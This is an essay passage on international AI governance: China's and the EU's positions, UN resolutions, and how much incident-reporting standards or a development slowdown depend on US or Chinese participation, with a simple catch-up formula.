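China wants humans to keep control of AI, and it wants AI adopted faster. In Shenzhen, Xi called AI an engine of growth and urged neighbouring economies to use it to upgrade their industries. China also objects to American controls on chip exports. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China therefore seems willing to discuss common rules, but it is unlikely to accept rules that preserve an American lead.

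The EU has gone furthest in making rules binding, although France and Germany have argued for a higher compute threshold. Its power comes mainly from its market, since the AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models there. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, and Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it was still bound by the Act and had to show that it complied in another way. Companies seem more willing to sign a voluntary standard when refusing would make it harder to satisfy a regulator.

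Countries without frontier AI developers can suffer from a cyberattack or pandemic that starts elsewhere, but they also want affordable access to AI and help using it. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The US led one on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led one on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. Support for both suggests that many governments don't want to choose between safety and access, or between the US and China.

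Countries without leading AI developers have little direct influence over a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. But they have votes in ISO and the UN, and some have customers, minerals or electricity that developers need. They have a reason to adopt a standard if it offers them incident warnings and free test tools. If it only restricts what they may build later, they have good reason to suspect that today's leaders in AI are protecting their position.

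### A standard without one of the leading states

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the US and the UK refused. Countries could easily split over a technical standard in the same way. How much that would matter depends on what the standard is for.

Standards for reporting incidents, isolating agents and describing test conditions would remain useful even if the United States or China didn't join. Each member would learn from the others' accidents, and its own laboratories would be less likely to cause one. China's absence wouldn't make an American company's test environment less secure. Companies from a country that stayed out might adopt the standards to sell in member countries, though this wouldn't affect models they kept for internal use.

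A limit on the pace of development is much more sensitive to who takes part. Suppose the members are *L* months ahead of a country outside the agreement and slow down to a fraction *s* of their normal pace, while the outsider keeps going at the old pace. The outsider catches up after

$$t = \frac{L}{1-s} \text{ months}$$

If members had a nine-month lead, they could work at half speed for 18 months or stop for nine months before they lost it. The outsider might catch up sooner by copying the members' models, or later if it relied on their discoveries and there were fewer to copy. A slowdown could therefore allow a limited time for safety research even if China didn't join, as long as the members were ahead and used the time well. It would allow very little if the US stayed out, because American companies build most of the leading models and would extend their lead.
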